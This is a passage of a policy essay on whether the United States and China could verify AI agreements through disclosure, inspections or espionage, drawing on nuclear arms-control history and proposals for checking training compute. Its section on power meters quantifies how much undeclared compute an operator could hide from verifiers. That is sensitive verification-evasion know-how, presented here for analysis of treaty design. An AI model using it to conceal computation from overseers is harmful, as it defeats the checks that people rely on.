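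Coe and Vaynman's model has fewer players and choices than the real contest, but they show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

### How severe the trade-off would be for AI

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian equipment, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Most of these problems apply to AI. Data centres are large and easy to find, but the same chips can train a military model or a shopping assistant. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this difficulty in cases where states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. An inspector who came to a frontier laboratory to check a training run might also learn about the company's methods and its defences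 against intruders.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press and civilian companies running the relevant sites than for one with a state-controlled press and military-run sites. China would therefore probably find inspections more dangerous than the United States would, even though American companies have more advanced methods to protect. So China might reject a scheme that treated both countries alike, even if the United States had accepted it.

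Refusing inspectors can be dangerous too. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. It had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the war if they had not threatened the regime. The evidence can't establish this, since the war had other causes. But a laboratory that kept inspectors out to protect its methods could raise the same suspicion.

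The most important reply from people who favour the pairing is that Coe and Vaynman explain why states fail to *limit* arms, whereas the pairing requires them only to share information. A state that notifies a rival of a large training run doesn't have to prove that it isn't doing anything else. The rival needs to believe only what the state declares, so much less inspection could be useful. This reply weakens if the rival is deciding whether to attack, because it will then care most about what the declaration omits.

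Coe and Vaynman also suggest ways to soften the trade-off. A third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state had complied, provided that both sides trusted it and neither had infiltrated it. Sensors can also limit what an inspection reveals. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Partial checks can also be enough. The nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out the military bases where work on a bomb might take place, and Coe and Vaynman think a stricter deal might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

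For AI, Harack and colleagues hope to replace human inspectors with cryptographic checks that confirm a rule was followed without revealing the computation. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments can also change their minds about the risk. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to missile inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* makes domestic change central to its explanation. According to New Books Network's summary (2026), a leadership transition or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes an agreement possible.

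Hawkish critics doubt that even good inspections would achieve much. Coe and Vaynman assume that A punishes any cheating it detects, but an August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so, and that American officials protect the arms-control process by keeping to agreements long after the other side has stopped. If China expected this, it could cheat regardless of what inspectors found. But an analysis in the magazine War on the Rocks concludes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that states have reached arms-control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones. Weak enforcement would be less of a problem for pure disclosure, because a rival caught in a false declaration would at least fail to reassure the other side.

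### Whether disclosure helps a rival catch up

Even without inspectors on site, information meant to reassure a rival could improve its AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary on safety cooperation, describes several ways this could happen. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also serve as training material for that skill. Research into how models work internally, though meant to make them safer, has inspired a few designs that use computing power more efficiently, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. Making a dangerous technology safer can also make it more usable. American officials once refused to give Pakistan *permissive action links*, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

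RAND also considers the objection that China's researchers would soon discover most American secrets anyway. That may be true, but it answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI now report that AI does a growing share of their research, which makes RAND's answer somewhat stronger than it was in January 2025.

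Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort the risks of cooperation into four categories. Joint work could

- advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone;
- improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure;
- give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

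Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification methods and shared safety protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint work on evaluations. A verification method can confirm a claim that one party has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, without uncovering anything new. An evaluation often includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. The instruction to "think step by step", for instance, began as a prompting technique and is now built into some models. Verification has risks too. Inspectors could notice weaknesses in a data centre's hardware, and a rival that helped design the method could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

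Their subject is research cooperation, so their ranking doesn't transfer directly to official reports. A state could disclose a test score without the questions or the techniques that produced it. But the disclosures that reveal least about the leader's methods are often the least useful to a worried rival. RAND recommends discussing risk-management rules, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and accident reporting. A government could learn a lot about how another country reports accidents without finding out whether that country's newest model can break into a power grid.

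The leading state may lose more than it gains from disclosure. The United States has more advanced methods to lose, so a leak through the disclosure channel would probably benefit China more than a similar leak from China would benefit the United States. In the earlier invented example, disclosure was worth up to $10 billion a year. A 1% chance each year of leaking a secret worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which would cancel that benefit. The leader should therefore refuse any check that might expose its most valuable methods, unless the reduction in the risk of attack is worth more than the expected loss from a leak.

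Disclosure looks better for the United States when one also considers what it would learn about China. American companies advertise their progress, while China's government can conceal much of what its companies and laboratories do, so Washington might learn more from reciprocal disclosure than Beijing would. The United States favoured inspections during the Cold War partly for a similar reason. The leading country also has a particular interest in avoiding a preventive attack, because its laboratories would be the main target.

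The side that is ahead can sometimes gain by sharing something without getting anything in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worked because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental launches, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. A chip count or the date of a training run is similarly simple, unlike a detailed account of why a model performed well on a test of dangerous capabilities.

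### What a declaration leaves out

Those who prefer to rely on spies point out that a government writes its own declarations. An inspector can count the chips at a declared data centre but can't visit one that nobody has mentioned. MAIM depends on spying, though Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it, list the surveillance of rival projects among the hard problems that have no purely technical solution.

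A state's declaration that it has no secret AI project should do almost nothing to reassure a rival, because a state with such a project would say the same. Information changes a rival's mind only if a cheat would find it hard to produce. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is running a secret project at 10%, and its spies would have a 60% chance of finding such a project within a year. If they find nothing in that year, the government should lower its estimate to about 4%. If tighter security cut the spies' chance of success to 5%, finding nothing would leave the estimate at about 9.5%, and an official denial would barely change it. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them.

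Rivals have sometimes relied on spying alone to verify arms limits. Coe and Vaynman note that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could limit the size and number of large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could easily see it. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles in fixed silos once satellites could count them. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are much harder to see and to distinguish from civilian software, and a training run is more like a cyber weapon. Harack and colleagues likewise say that a state's own intelligence reveals only the broad shape of a rival's AI activity, such as its investment in data centres and power.

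Iraq shows what human sources can reveal and how badly they can mislead. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. No official channel would have produced that information. But American agencies then knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they were not surprised to find no evidence of new weapons, and in 2002 they still wrongly concluded that Iraq was pursuing them. A government that has caught its rival lying once may discount every true statement the rival makes afterwards.

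A commenter on the forum post *Contain and Verify the Endgame of US China AI Competition* suggests that if both countries leak or spy enough, the result might be a rough transparency that needs no agreement and prevents either from gaining a decisive lead. Poor security could even make cooperation easier, since states that have already lost perfect secrecy have less to fear from a shared data centre. The commenter admits that this balance isn't exactly stable.

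The idea partly describes the present. If the United States is ahead, China has more reason to be afraid, and it probably also has the better view because security at American laboratories is weak. But this arrangement is accidental, and it would end as soon as American companies protected themselves properly. It is also lopsided, because if a country with much tighter secrecy overtook the United States, Washington would be frightened and poorly informed.

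### Why spying may not calm a rival either

Reliance on spies also has critics among people who take MAIM seriously. The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts much of MAIM's strategic reasoning but doubts that either country can watch the other well enough. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a bid for superintelligence, it might sabotage a harmless project. If it missed a powerful new model design, China could reach superintelligence unopposed.

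The commentary gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, compute and data centres are poor measures of progress because new methods can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025, despite years of American attention to China's AI. Progress could also come in bursts too short for intelligence services to detect and interpret. Development is spread across many laboratories and sites, so there is a lot to watch. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress may be able to steal its methods too.

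The strongest reason not to treat espionage as a substitute for disclosure is that a government can't be sure what a spy it catches was after. If an American company discovered a Chinese agent with access to its internal test results and training code, the US government couldn't know whether the agent was there to warn Beijing or to copy the model, and would be foolish to assume the more innocent purpose. The discovery could lead to arrests, retaliation and even tighter security, leaving China with less information and a new grievance. An official report of the same test results wouldn't raise this suspicion. According to the commentary, the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but failed missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

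States can also feed spies false information. The commentary predicts that states will understate their progress, possibly with help from AI, to avoid sabotage. Official declarations have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because they let a deceiver communicate directly with the rival's leaders. The commentary recommends watching more indicators, including new algorithms and more efficient use of data, and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. It doesn't propose declarations, but each of its recommendations would be easier to carry out with some cooperation from the state under observation.

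Official information and spying may therefore work best together. A declaration gives an intelligence service specific claims to test, and a single stolen document or satellite picture can prove one of them false, which makes lying riskier. If inspectors are covering the declared sites, agents can concentrate on looking for undeclared ones. Most clues to a hidden data centre lie outside the laboratories, in chip sales, construction, electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers, so a company can protect its own systems without hiding those clues.

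The size of the hidden part then matters a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has since proposed an agreement under which the United States and China could check each other's AI development. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he considers this feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. If he is right, spies would have to worry about the remaining 1%. In a hypothetical country with ten million advanced chips, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. They would be harder to use together if they were scattered across small sites, but a rival couldn't ignore them.

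A complete count of chips would not reveal a secret gain in efficiency. A company might not report the method behind it even to its own government, so a rival would probably need a source inside the laboratory to learn of it.

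## Whether inspections have replaced spying between rivals before

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. From 1955 onwards they tried most of the possible mixtures of spying and official disclosure, but disclosure never replaced spying. Some treaties reduced what each side had to find out for itself, and some legally protected part of the spying.

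| Agreement or offer | What each side told the other | What it kept back | How the other side checked | What happened to spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies offer (1955) | Nothing, because Moscow refused | Everything | It couldn't | Went on, with spy planes and then satellites |
| SALT I, limits on missile launchers (1972) | Very little | Missile designs, warheads, factories | Its own satellites and radar | Satellites gained legal protection |
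| INF, a ban on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Number, type, size and location of the banned missiles | The insides of factories, other weapons | Inspections, monitors at factory gates, satellites | Went on; satellites stayed protected |
| START I, cuts in long-range weapons (1991) | The same for long-range weapons, plus flight-test data | Warhead designs | Inspections, satellites, its own recordings of test flights | Went on; satellites stayed protected |
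| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons stocks and relevant plants | Unrelated trade and military secrets | International inspectors | Went on, and can prompt an inspection |
| New START (2010) | Numbers and locations twice a year, notices of changes, some flight-test data | Warhead designs | Up to 18 inspections a year, satellites | Went on, and became the main source after 2023 |

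### An offer of openness that Moscow took for spying

At a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union something close to verified disclosure. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let it photograph them from the air. Neither side would have had to give up any weapons first. Eisenhower admitted that nobody had found an inspection method that could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, so he proposed using photographs to check whether the other side was preparing a surprise attack.

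The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, doubted that the aerial inspection plan would lead to arms reductions and wanted inspection to cover other countries too, according to Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* of March 1956. By August, the Soviet government had rejected aerial inspection as "an intelligence operation", according to Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* of 4 August 1956. Eisenhower replied in that letter that this kind of intelligence was desirable and in the interest of peace. The CIA had sent its first U-2 spy plane over Moscow and Leningrad one month earlier.

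The offer may not have been entirely sincere. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a History channel article, reports that Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would refuse and expected the refusal to make them look like the obstacle to arms control. The article also says that Soviet leaders wanted to hide how far behind they were. Communist Party leader Nikita Khrushchev was claiming to have numerous intercontinental missiles, and American cameras would have shown that the claim was false. So the side that is behind may also refuse disclosure, even though it has fewer technical secrets to lose. A Chinese government that wanted to appear level with American AI companies would have the same reason to refuse.

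Spying then supplied the information that disclosure would have, but with more errors and more political damage. In 1956 a U-2 flight photographed a large number of bombers at one Soviet base. American analysts assumed that other bases held similar numbers, but the whole fleet was at that one base. Their estimate helped to justify an American build-up that peaked at more than 2,500 bombers, and only later flights showed that the Soviet lead did not exist. A blueprint of the kind Eisenhower had proposed, listing the bombers at each base, might have prevented the mistake if the Americans had believed it.

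U-2 flights caused political damage in May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down one of the planes. Eisenhower refused to apologise and said such flights were necessary without an open skies agreement. The Soviet delegation then left a summit in Paris where the two governments had planned to discuss a possible test ban or arms control treaty, according to *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

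NATO and Warsaw Pact countries eventually signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992 and began regular flights in 2002. The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, allowed only sensors that every member could buy, and let any member get copies of the pictures from any flight. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Russia followed in 2021, complaining that the remaining members wouldn't promise to withhold the pictures from the United States. The treaty probably mattered most to members without good satellites of their own.

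### Satellites with a legal right to look

By the early 1970s both superpowers could count missile silos from space. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes intensive American research on ways to verify limits without entering the other side's territory. The SALT I agreements, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, therefore relied on *national technical means*, a state's own satellites and sensors. To make this workable, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal things from them, according to the text published by the American non-profit group NTI. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

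Non-interference rules are the clearest case of rivals giving spying a legal place. They protected satellites watching missile fields, but an agent inside a missile factory was still a criminal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives examples of what such rules forbid, including jamming satellites and covering mobile missiles with nets. It also quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, who remembered non-interference as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement. It was probably easy because both countries had satellites and neither could do much about the other's.

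A similar promise for AI would also require little of the states making it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban on burying data centres, which could also cover disguising them or hiding their power supply. But the promise would protect only what satellites can see, and strong laboratory security could limit what a rival learns about activity inside.

Legal satellite surveillance also made later inspections easier to accept. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection exposes nothing extra if the rival's intelligence services have already found whatever the inspectors might see by accident. The Soviet Union gave up less by admitting Americans to a missile base they had been photographing for twenty years than it would have by admitting them in 1955, before satellites. An AI company with excellent security would be closer to the Soviet position in 1955, because inspectors might see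 things its rivals had not already found.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty between them with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

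Each government first declared its missiles, and from July 1988 the other's inspectors visited the declared sites to confirm the inventory. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed and later made further visits at short notice. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, the United States carried out at least 452 of these inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams at its own sites.

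Inspectors had the hardest job at factories. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on building a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Under the treaty the United States could station up to 30 inspectors there permanently, and the Soviet Union sent its own to a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, as FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes. The monitors never entered the factory. According to Baker, they

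- watched the perimeter with a fence and sensors or cameras, so that nothing could leave unnoticed;
- let any object large enough to hold a banned missile leave only through a few agreed exits, with advance notice;
- looked at each such object, measured and weighed it, and used an X-ray scanner when that wasn't enough;
- kept their own power supply, and examined any blocked-up tunnels leading out of the site.

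The Soviet Union could therefore prove that it wasn't shipping SS-20s without showing how it made anything else. Baker also describes precautions against spying during ordinary visits. The hosts escorted the inspectors everywhere, controlled their travel, and checked or supplied their equipment. The inspectors could test supplied equipment against a known standard in case the hosts had tampered with it.

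Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and raised the matter with Moscow from 2013 onwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied it. By then intelligence was the main way to detect violations, and it apparently worked, but it was a poor way to convince others. Washington didn't publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017 or a detailed account of the violation until late 2018, and it left the treaty in 2019. Intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources and methods, whereas inspectors can report what they saw with their escorts present.

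### Test flights and covered warheads

A missile on a test flight broadcasts *telemetry*, radio data on its acceleration, fuel and warhead release, so that its designers can assess its performance. The United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's signals and could work out how many warheads a new missile could carry, unless the signals were encrypted. Under START I, they agreed not to encrypt or jam the data, send it in a narrow beam, or store it in a capsule that falls to the ground, except in up to 11 cases a year. They also agreed to exchange recordings of the telemetry. Each country could compare the recordings it received with what its own antennas had picked up, so a country that faked a recording risked being caught.

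This is the closest precedent for sharing the results of AI tests, because it covered performance as well as numbers. But anyone with the right radar can observe a missile test, while a company can test a model in a closed room, where outsiders can't pick up a signal to compare with the published score.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and bases twice a year and notified each other of any changes. They also exchanged telemetry from up to five missile launches a year to reassure each other, although they no longer needed it to check any limit. Advocates of AI disclosure also want to reassure rivals.

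Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them but not see their shape. Checking even one missile per visit can deter cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, a year's ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and two years of checks would have about an 88% chance.

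New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such bases. Russia said it would respect the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. American officials said they could no longer certify Russia's compliance, though they doubted it had gone far over the limit. Satellites can count missiles but not the warheads inside them, which inspectors had counted.

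In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals with no agreed limits or inspections. Each government again had to rely mainly on its own intelligence, and the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites lapsed too. A simpler arrangement outlasted the inspections. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Giving notice takes little effort, reveals little about the missile and prevents the other side from mistaking a test for an attack. This is encouraging for proposals that a state should tell its rival before a very large training run.

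### Proving a fact without showing the object

Inspectors can count warheads under covers but can't tell whether they are real. They could find out by measuring a warhead's radiation, but the measurements would reveal its design. An *information barrier* is a sealed device meant to solve this problem. It takes the measurements, compares them with agreed thresholds (for example, whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium) and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, worked on this from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use. Both sides have to trust the device: the warhead's owner needs to know that the device has no hidden transmitter or memory, and the inspector needs to know that it doesn't always show green.

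In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids secret measurements. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The inspectors choose a missile at random at an active base and take one of its warheads as a reference. A country is unlikely to keep dummies on missiles that it relies on.
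2. The host brings a second warhead, due for dismantling, and claims that it is the same type.
3. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors, and loads each detector with a count in advance. The load is 10,000 minus the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through at that spot. If 3,000 would get through, the load is 7,000.
4. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the second warhead.
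5. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and each detector adds what it receives to its load.
6. The inspectors read the totals. Behind a genuine warhead every detector shows about 10,000, give or take 100 for chance, so the picture is flat and contains no trace of the design.

If the second object is a dummy that lets 4,000 neutrons through at that spot, the detector there shows 11,000, far outside the normal variation. The host could try to hide this by loading one set of detectors with 6,000 instead of 7,000. But half the time the coin toss would put that set behind the reference, where it would show 9,000. A host who tried this with ten dummies, each with its own coin toss, would go undetected on all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

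Researchers tested the principle in 2016 on patterns of metal cubes, but no treaty uses it. The method proves only that two objects match, so inspectors also need to know that the reference object is genuine. Engineers hope to use cryptography to get similar results for computations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a less technical approach, known as *managed access*. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in that country. The host must admit the inspectors but may protect what has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another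 way that it isn't breaking the treaty.

Managed access would be useful for most of an AI laboratory, such as its offices and server halls, but much less useful for the computers, because those are what an inspector would need to examine. It is also largely untested in real disputes, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Trade secrets, eavesdropping and air strikes

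The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put defence work and companies' confidential information at risk and still wouldn't catch cheats. According to Harack and colleagues, offensive and defensive biology are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have had to look into the civilian biotechnology industry. They add that the great powers didn't expect secret violations to seriously threaten their security.

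AI laboratories have more in common with biotechnology companies than with missile factories. Commercial rivals run them, their most valuable property is know-how, and the same work has peaceful and military uses. The second reason is less likely to apply to AI, because governments think that a rival's AI could threaten them. The biological case also shows the risk of doing without inspections. The Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after joining the convention, and the West learned its scale largely from scientists who defected.

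In Iraq, intelligence services used the inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that the UN teams would help his enemies, and this fear was partly justified, because the CIA had a role in the teams and was in contact with coup plotters. In early 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The bombing targets included the security organisations that guarded Saddam. These organisations were also hiding weapons, which was an argument for listening to them. But the inspectors had left just before the bombing, and inspections didn't resume for almost four years. The new inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, and their chief, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments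 to inspectors.

The IAEA depends on a similar one-way flow of intelligence. Baker explains that it routinely checks the nuclear sites that states declare but relies partly on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones. Before the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their inspections. Many states have since accepted stronger rules that let inspectors visit nearly any location. Baker finds no known major failures under these rules or under the INF, START and New START inspections, although there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating. All of these systems operated alongside satellites and spies, so their record can't show how well declarations and inspections would work between rivals who had shut out each other's spies.

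In 2025 Iran complained that information had flowed from the inspectors to its rivals. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency's report had given the attackers a pretext. Iranian news outlets published what they described as captured Israeli documents, which they said proved that the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country.

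The evidence that inspectors passed targeting information to Israel is weak. The agency denied working for Israel, and no independent body has confirmed the documents. Israel also had excellent sources of its own. Its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018, and in June 2025 they launched drones from inside Iran. Western governments had already publicly exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009.

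Iran's complaint is stronger if it doesn't depend on a leak, because an attacker could use the agency's regular reports both to justify a strike and to choose targets. The reports described how much enriched uranium Iran had and how many centrifuges it was running at each plant. This doesn't show that the inspections caused the attack, and they may have delayed it by showing for years that Iran hadn't built a bomb. But a government considering whether to declare its AI data centres will probably notice that Iran's declared sites were bombed. The attackers also lost information, because the agency could no longer say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, a stock of more than 400 kilograms.

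### What carries over from missiles to models

Baker is fairly optimistic about applying this record to AI. He argues that if engineers find ways to check AI chips without exposing what they compute, the remaining obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, so telling a rival where data centres are would have a precedent. He also notes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, which suggests starting with a limited arrangement that governments can expand quickly. His argument covers only large training runs on specialised chips, and it depends on methods that weren't ready when he wrote.

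Chips are the part of AI that most resembles missiles, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that if governments let inspectors in, they could begin at once to count chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. This would combine the INF inventory with the monitoring at Votkinsk. A declaration of the number of chips at each site would also be easier to disprove than a national total alone, because a single visit could show that it was false. Baker makes the same point about missiles.

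Models don't have these advantages. When American inspectors certified the destruction of the last SS-20 launchers in May 1991, they knew that those launchers were gone. A government that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have an identical copy elsewhere, which inspecting the first computer won't reveal. Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk worked because missiles are too large to smuggle out by hand, but several terabytes of weights fit on a few portable drives. Inspectors would also struggle to establish what a model is for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and research into how models work internally hasn't yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

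Strong weight security would make a model a little more like a missile in a silo. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This is another reason to pair security with verification, because a rival can't keep track of a model that thieves have spread around the world. But the owner controls the security measures, and the rival would also have to believe that the owner had made no other copies before the monitoring began. No existing arms control inspection could confirm this.

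## Whether training compute can be checked without exposing models

Chips are easier to track than models, which anyone with access can copy. Proposals for verified disclosure usually start with training compute, because a government's declaration of compute is a claim about machines and electricity. Harack and colleagues point out that data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, are harder to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that the chips depend on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the smallest circuits.

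A compute total also reveals little about how to build a model. It shows the scale and approximate cost of the training, but not the model's design, data or training techniques. The United States briefly collected this figure from its own companies under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required them to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The total reveals more when a rival also knows the model's test scores, because the two together show how efficient the training was.

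### What a rival can check from outside

Suppose a state declares a 90-day training run, slightly shorter than the earlier example, on 100,000 chips at one site. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which makes it roughly equal to an H100, the NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a common unit. The state says the chips ran at 40% of full speed for the 90 days (7.8 million seconds), for a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

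The rival can first look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this site should draw about 100. That much power requires large cooling equipment and transmission lines, which satellites can see. Electricity records, if the rival can get them, should show about 216 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. The rival can also check chip sales. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, so a company that declared 100,000 chips but had bought 300,000 would probably attract questions.

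If all this evidence agreed, the rival would know that the site could have done the declared training, but couldn't rule out that it had also done other work. At full speed, the chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Real training never comes close to full speed, but an outsider can't tell how much of the 60% of capacity not accounted for by the declared training was ordinary waste and how much was used for a second, secret job.

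A trusted electricity meter at the site would be of limited help. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work a cheating operator could hide behind an honest-looking power reading. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, the energy used per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format and partly with the numbers being multiplied. An operator can do the declared work using little energy, let the verifier assume it needed more, and use the difference for undeclared work.

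The table applies their upper bounds to the hypothetical site, assuming its chips behave like the A100. The first two rows are for a verifier that already knows which number format the declared work used.

| What the verifier has | Most work the operator could hide, as a share of the chips' capacity | At the hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers | 1.16 | 9 × 10²⁶ |
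| Power meter, if the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter, plus re-runs of the declared work under the strictest conditions | 0.059 | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The first share is greater than 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, though 8-bit numbers are poorly suited to training. These bounds assume the worst case on every point at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. At this site, that would be enough for a secret job about as large as the declared one. Re-running the declared work reduces the possible hidden work to about 15% of the declared total, so the important question is how a rival could re-run a company's training without seeing it.

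### Committing to a training run and re-running samples

The scheme relies on *cryptographic commitments*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file or make a different file with the same code. A company can hand over the code now, keep the file secret, and later prove that the file it reveals is the original.

Harack and colleagues combine commitments with the neutral data centre introduced earlier. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' claims about the models they have trained, contains a detailed procedure for the sampling. Adapted to two states, it would work like this:

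1. The prover's machines divide the training run into short segments. For each segment they save the weights at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
2. They hash these records, combine the hashes into a single code, and send only that code to the verifier. From then on the prover can't alter a record without being caught if the verifier checks it.
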